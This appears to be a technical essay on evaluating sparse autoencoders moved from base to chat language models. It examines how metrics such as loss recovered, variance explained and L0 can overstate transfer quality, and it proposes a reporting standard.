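Adding the directions of these latents to the starting model had nearly the same effect as the training. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. Accuracy regardless of format changed only modestly, so most of this gain came from putting answers in a form the grading program could read. Another 2,000 training steps improved the reasoning itself, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

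If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens directions the model already has, a base SAE should transfer well, except perhaps at the last layer. Du and colleagues' experiment can't confirm this, because their SAE had seen activations from the trained checkpoints. They also started from a chat model, so the changes from base to chat had already happened. And they measured change through the SAE's own latents, so they would have missed any new direction the SAE failed to learn.

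One could directly test whether the original dictionary becomes less suitable as training continues by training the same SAE on the starting model alone, then comparing its FVU and loss increase at each checkpoint with those of the pooled SAE. The long run would be the most informative, since that is where the model's reasoning improved.

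## Which choices of metric, text and baseline flatter transfer

A base SAE can look like a near-perfect substitute for a chat model's own SAE or a poor one, depending on how the experimenter scores it. Most of the usual scoring choices are reasonable, but several make transfer look better than it is, and one can make it look worse. Re-scoring the published numbers shows how much each choice matters.

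### The zero-ablation floor

In Mistral's Instruct model, the base SAE recovers 98.85% of the loss and the native SAE recovers 99.01%. The gap looks negligible because zero ablation does so much damage that any working SAE scores close to 100%. A reader can remove this effect without knowing the ablated loss, by dividing one unrecovered share by the other:

$$\frac{1 - \text{loss recovered}_{\text{transferred}}}{1 - \text{loss recovered}_{\text{native}}} = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{transferred}}}{\Delta L_{\text{native}}}$$

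Both SAEs share the same host and text, so the gap between ablated and clean loss cancels in the ratio of their loss increases. For Mistral this ratio is 1.15/0.99, so the base SAE's loss increase is 16% larger than the native SAE's. The rounded increases that Kissane and colleagues published, 0.10 and 0.08 nats, would put the difference at 25%.

| Host and text | Native SAE | Transferred SAE | Loss increase, transferred against native |
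|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct, its own answers | 97.67% | 97.42% | 11% larger |
| Mistral Instruct, Pile | 99.01% | 98.85% | 16% larger |
| Mistral Instruct, Pile with extreme-norm activations | 99.01% | 98.38% | 64% larger |
| Mistral base, Pile | 98.71% | 96.82% | 147% larger |
| Gemma 1 2B chat, Pile | 99.40% | 25.32% | 124 times as large |

The percentages in the first four rows differ by at most about two points, but the extra damage ranges from 0.1 to 1.5 times the native SAE's damage.

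The ratio can also mislead. If a native SAE raised the loss by 0.001 nats and a base SAE by 0.003, the ratio would be 3, but the difference would be too small to matter. Gemma 1's very large ratio comes partly from its native SAE, which raises the loss very little on this text. The ratio should therefore be reported with the loss increase in nats.

Zero ablation does have advantages. It requires no estimate of the mean activation, most earlier papers used it, and it never changes which of two SAEs scores higher in the same host. It also exposes complete failures such as Gemma 1's. But two SAEs whose scores differ by a fraction of a point are not necessarily equally good.

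### Compute-equivalent loss

A loss increase in nats doesn't depend on the floor, but few people can say whether 0.10 nats is a lot. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed converting the increase into training compute. They trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the model. With this SAE spliced in, GPT-4 had the same loss as a language model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. In a footnote, they report that the same SAE's loss recovered is 98.2% under zero ablation.

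The conversion needs a scaling curve, which describes how a model's loss falls as its developers spend more compute. A common form is $L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$, where $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. If $C$ is the compute the host received and $C'$ is the compute that would have produced the spliced loss, then

$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(1 + \frac{\Delta L}{L_{\text{clean}} - E}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

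A small $\alpha$ makes the exponent large, so a modest loss increase can correspond to most of the compute. The next table applies the formula to Mistral's base model on the Pile, with an assumed $\alpha$ of 0.15 and two assumed values for the gap between the clean loss and $E$.

| Model | Loss recovered | Compute share if the distance is 0.3 nats | Compute share if it is 0.6 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
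| Mistral base with its native SAE | 98.71% | 12% | 31% |
| Mistral base with the Instruct SAE | 96.82% | 1% | 8% |
| Mistral Instruct, nothing spliced in | – | 4% | 16% |

Under either assumption, a gap of less than two points in loss recovered becomes a several-fold difference in compute. But the shares depend heavily on $E$, which nobody can observe directly. OpenAI had trained a series of smaller models with GPT-4's architecture and training set-up, which presumably gave the researchers a curve for estimating $E$. Most people who test a released SAE have no such series for their host model.

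The last row of the table shows a bigger problem for base-to-chat tests. Fine-tuning trained Mistral to answer users rather than continue web pages, and this alone raised its loss on the Pile by 0.19 nats. On the compute-equivalent scale, that increase would wrongly imply that at least 84% of the model's training had been wasted. The pretraining curve describes base models on pretraining text, and there is no equivalent for a chat model on its own answers. Compute-equivalent loss therefore suits tests with a base model as host, and could at least measure an SAE's quality before transfer.

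Kissane and colleagues recommended this idea, crediting a comment by Gao, but no published base-to-chat test appears to use it.

### Scores near the ceiling

Loss recovered also changes little once an SAE is reasonably good. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested how much data an SAE needs by training four SAE designs on web-text activations from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. The reference SAEs had a budget of 500 million activations. For the others, they kept a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations and changed no other settings.

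The paper states that all runs had the same number of training steps and that each run used every selected activation only once. These can't both be true with a fixed batch size, so it is unclear whether the small runs repeated their data or ended earlier.

The next table gives the results for one SAE design on Qwen3-8B, with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of about 86.

| Measure | 5 million | 50 million | 500 million |
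|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Accuracy of a language model's descriptions of latents | 85.2% | 86.7% | 86.6% |
| Accuracy at recognising a concept from one latent | 70.3% | 69.2% | 66.9% |
| Latents with a counterpart in the 500-million SAE | 66% | 85% | – |
| Latents with a close match in the 500-million SAE | 1.1% | 18.2% | – |

To find counterparts, the researchers paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent has a counterpart if both pairings give it the same partner. A close match also requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both pairings.

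A hundredfold difference in data thus changes loss recovered by only half a point, though just 1.1% of latents are closely matched. Some mismatch is expected, because SAEs differ between training runs even when the data are the same. In five models where Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from different random starts, 47% to 63% of latents had a match in another run. The 1.1% is very low even compared with that range, which came from a looser test that used only the decoder.

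The half-point difference is also not negligible, because the unrecovered share rises from 1.1% to 1.6%, which means the SAE trained on 5 million activations leaves roughly 45% more loss unrecovered. In Gemma 2 2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared pairs of SAEs with matching settings and found small but consistent gaps between the smallest and largest budgets, of 0.5 points for one design and 0.7 for another. Both gaps were well beyond chance in paired tests. Loss recovered still varies with SAE quality near its ceiling, but the differences are small and easy to overlook.

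These SAEs all ran in the models they were trained on, so the study doesn't measure transfer, but its results limit what we can conclude from a transfer score. If two SAEs for the same model can differ by only half a point yet share almost no latents, a base SAE that scores within half a point of the native one may also share almost none with it. The compressed scale matters less to someone who only wants to know whether an SAE is good enough to keep the host model working, and Ghosh and colleagues conclude that small budgets often suffice for that purpose.

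### Text that the chat model predicts badly

On the Pile, the base model's SAE raises the loss of Qwen 1.5's chat model by 0.24 nats, while the chat model's own SAE raises it by 0.43. One hypothesis is that the base SAE drops part of what fine-tuning added. This would damage the chat model but also move it back towards the base model, which predicts the Pile much better, so the increase in loss would understate the damage.

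If the hypothesis is right, the base SAE should gain most on text that the chat model predicts worst. In Qwen it does:

| Text | Clean loss | Loss increase, base SAE | Loss increase, native SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chat model's own answers | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Pile | 2.99 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Users' prompts | 4.20 | −0.51 | 2.35 |

The pull might also explain why transfer in Mistral works so much better in one direction. On the Pile, the base SAE adds 0.014 nats more than the native SAE in the Instruct model, while the Instruct SAE adds 0.167 nats more than the native SAE in the base model. Suppose that transfer does the same damage $d$ in both directions, and that each SAE also pulls its host towards the model it came from. The pull then lowers the loss by $g$ in the Instruct model and raises it by $g$ in the base model:

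$$d - g = 0.014, \qquad d + g = 0.167$$

This gives a $d$ of about 0.09 nats and a $g$ of about 0.08. The pull would be about two fifths of the 0.19-nat gap between the two clean models, which is plausible. The true added loss from moving the base SAE into the Instruct model would then be six times the added loss measured on the Pile.

Other results fit less well. The same two equations for Qwen give a negative $d$, which would mean that transfer repaired the host, so at least Qwen's weak native SAE must also play a part. On users' prompts in Mistral, which the Instruct model predicts badly, the native SAE lowers the loss by 0.08 nats and the base SAE doesn't lower it. A splice can also reduce the loss on badly predicted text by making an overconfident host's predictions less confident, without moving them towards the base model's.

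KL divergence would settle most of this. The experimenter would run the chat model on the Pile with each SAE and measure how far its predictions move from the clean chat model's:

- If the base SAE moves them less than the native SAE does, it really is the more faithful of the two in this host, and the native SAE is simply weak.
- If the base SAE moves them more and still has the lower loss, the low loss isn't a sign of fidelity.

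Showing that the predictions move towards the base model in particular also requires measuring their KL divergence from the clean base model. Flatter predictions alone could reduce this divergence, so the comparison needs a control, such as the clean chat model with its temperature raised until its predictions are as uncertain as the spliced host's. If the spliced host is closer to the base model than this control is, its predictions have moved towards the base model and not only become flatter.

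Web text is still a reasonable choice for a first test, since it is available in any quantity and greedily generated answers have their own bias. Testing on both kinds of text takes little compute, and if they disagree about which SAE is better, the pull-back effect is one of the first explanations to check.

### Equal damage in both models

A base SAE that badly damages both the base and the chat model can still seem to transfer perfectly if it raises the loss equally in both. In Gemma 2 2B, Farrell and colleagues measured increases of 0.8631 nats in the base model and 0.8860 in the chat version, a difference of only 2.7%.

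Both loss increases are very large, possibly because the splice included start-of-sequence tokens. A large error shared by both models can hide the effect of transfer. Suppose those tokens caused 0.80 nats of the increase in each model, which would roughly fit the experiments on extreme-norm activations. All other tokens would then account for 0.063 nats in the base model and 0.086 in the chat model, a difference of 36% instead of 2.7%. The real split is unknown, and the damage from different tokens needn't add up, but the example shows why a ratio close to 1 is weak evidence of good transfer when both increases are large.

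Comparing one SAE across two host models can still show whether transfer has failed badly, even without a native SAE as a baseline. In Gemma 1 2B, splicing in the base SAE increases loss by 0.45 nats in the base model and by 6.99 nats in the chat model.

### A native SAE with a different L0

SAEs with more active latents usually have an advantage unrelated to transfer. Ghosh and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using different sparsity penalties, and these SAEs show how large the advantage is.

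| L0, 5 million activations | Loss recovered | L0, 500 million activations | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83 | 95.6% | 84 | 96.4% |
| 158 | 96.9% | 163 | 97.7% |
| 270 | 97.5% | 271 | 98.4% |
| 600 | 98.2% | 564 | 99.0% |

An SAE trained on 5 million activations, with an L0 of 158, scores higher than one trained on 500 million, with an L0 of 84. Comparing only these two would suggest that training on less data makes a better SAE.

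In Mistral's Instruct model, the base SAE has about 25% more active latents than the native SAE (an L0 of 126 against 101). In the 500-million runs, going from 84 to 163 active latents lowers the unrecovered share from 3.6% to 2.3%. If the loss increase follows a power law between those points, 25% more active latents reduce it by about 14%. At equal L0, the base SAE's loss increase might then be about 35% larger than the native SAE's, instead of 16%. This correction is rough because it comes from another model and assumes that latents which switch on because of the transfer are as useful as latents an SAE was trained to use. If the latents switched on by the transfer are mostly noise, the correction should be smaller.

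Reconstruction error seems to depend less on L0. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that relates the error of their GPT-4 SAEs to the total number of latents and the number active. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents, the formula implies that going from 101 to 126 active latents lowers the error by only about 3%. In Mistral's Instruct model, the base SAE's squared error is 26% larger than the native SAE's, and it would be about 30% larger at equal L0.

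Adjusting for sparsity can also favor the base SAE. In Qwen's chat model, the base SAE has a third fewer active latents on the Pile than the native SAE, so part of its poor reconstruction there could be due to sparsity.

The SAE's design also affects the loss recovered. With an L0 of about 80, the ReLU SAE in the table recovers 96.4% of the loss, but a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens, recovers 98.7% with the same width and data. The ReLU SAE therefore leaves almost three times as much loss unrecovered. An old ReLU SAE trained on the chat model would be a very easy baseline for a modern SAE transferred from the base model to beat.

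A better way to compare the two SAEs at the same L0 is to train native SAEs at several levels of sparsity and read off their score at the L0 that the base SAE has in the chat model. The Gemma 2 9B SAEs from Lieberum and colleagues allow this. An experimenter could instead force both SAEs to the same L0 by keeping only the strongest latents at test time, but Gao and colleagues found that the regular relation between reconstruction error and loss can break down when the number of active latents changes after training. Forcing L0 to match would also hide a real effect of transfer, since a change in L0 is one sign that the SAE doesn't fit the new model.

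### Variance explained across models

Kutsyk and colleagues ran two SAEs in the base models they were trained on before moving them to fine-tuned versions. The SAE for Gemma 1 2B explained 97% of the variance and raised the loss by 0.51 nats. The one for Mistral 7B explained 68% but raised the loss by only 0.15 nats. For each percentage point of unexplained variance, the loss rose by about 0.17 nats in Gemma and 0.005 in Mistral, more than a 30-fold difference.

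So a score of 97% in one model can be worse than 68% in another. One likely cause is that the share of variance held by PC1, the direction along which activations vary most, differs greatly between models. At the middle layers, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 9B, 78% in Gemma 2 2B and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Their SAEs missed between 12% and 33% of the variance outside PC1, so models with very different total scores look fairly similar when PC1 is excluded.

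The relationship between reconstruction error and downstream loss also depends on the type of SAE. Gao and colleagues found that, at the same reconstruction error and L0, a TopK SAE raised GPT-2's loss less than SAEs with other activation functions did. So even within one host model, variance explained doesn't reliably show whether a transferred TopK SAE or a native ReLU SAE raises the loss less.

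Within one host model and one SAE design, variance explained can understate how well an SAE transfers. In Mistral's Instruct model, the base SAE explains 8.3 percentage points less variance than the native SAE, but its loss on the Pile is only 0.014 nats higher. Lieberum and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in Gemma 2 9B. The missing variance has little effect on the average prediction, but it may contain what fine-tuning added.

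Unlike the loss, variance explained depends only on the activations, so a base SAE can't gain on this metric from text that the chat model predicts badly. In Qwen's chat model, the native SAE explains the most variance on the Pile, on users' prompts and on the model's own answers, whereas which SAE ranks first by loss depends on the text.

### A reporting standard

A base-to-chat test would avoid most of these problems if it reported the following:

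1. A native SAE of the same design and width, with the same amount of training data, at several levels of sparsity. If the only native SAE available differs in any of these, the report should state how.
2. The clean, spliced and ablated losses to at least three decimals, and the L0 of each SAE in the chat model. Two decimals can't resolve a difference of 0.014 nats.
3. The loss increase of the transferred SAE minus that of the native one, and their ratio, with an error estimate from comparing the two SAEs document by document.
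4. The KL divergence from the clean chat model for both SAEs, on web documents and on answers sampled at temperature 1.
5. Centred and pooled variance explained, with and without the host's PC1.
6. All scores both with and without extreme-norm activations, and an explanation of what happened to those positions during the splice.

Claims about individual latents need separate evidence, such as steering the chat model with them or checking what they respond to there.

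The next table applies this to the base SAE in Qwen 1.5's chat model, as far as the published data allow. All the figures are from Kissane and colleagues, and the ratios of loss increases are calculated from the percentages of loss recovered.

| Text | Measure | Native SAE | Base SAE | Base SAE against native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, extreme-norm activations excluded | L0 | 27 | 18 | 33% fewer |
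| | Squared error | 198 | 344 | 74% larger |
| | Variance explained | 76.1% | 59.2% | 16.9 points lower |
| | Loss recovered | 95.75% | 97.64% | 1.89 points higher |
| | Loss increase | 0.43 | 0.24 | 44% smaller |
| Pile, all tokens | L0 | 28 | 46 | 64% more |
| | Variance explained | 76.2% | −160.2% | 236 points lower |
| | Loss recovered | 95.73% | 93.08% | 2.65 points lower |
| | Loss increase | 0.43 | 0.70 | 62% larger |
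| The chat model's own answers, extreme-norm activations excluded | L0 | 43 | 30 | 30% fewer |
| | Variance explained | 66.6% | 57.0% | 9.6 points lower |
| | Loss recovered | 95.87% | 95.13% | 0.74 points lower |
| | Loss increase | 0.58 | 0.69 | 18% larger |
| Any | KL divergence | not measured | not measured | – |
| Any | Variance explained outside PC1 | not measured | not measured | – |
| Any | Compute-equivalent loss | not measured | not measured | – |

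The base SAE beats the native one only on loss on filtered web text. Its loss is worse when extreme-norm activations are included or when the text is the chat model's own answers, and its reconstructions are worse throughout. The table as a whole suggests that the base SAE is a moderately worse substitute on ordinary tokens and a bad one wherever the chat model has extreme-norm activations, but someone who published only the first loss recovered figure could claim that it is better than the native SAE. The 18% on the model's own answers is probably the fairest single estimate of how much the transfer hurts performance, but it comes from about 50 greedily generated answers, and the native SAE used 13 more latents per token.
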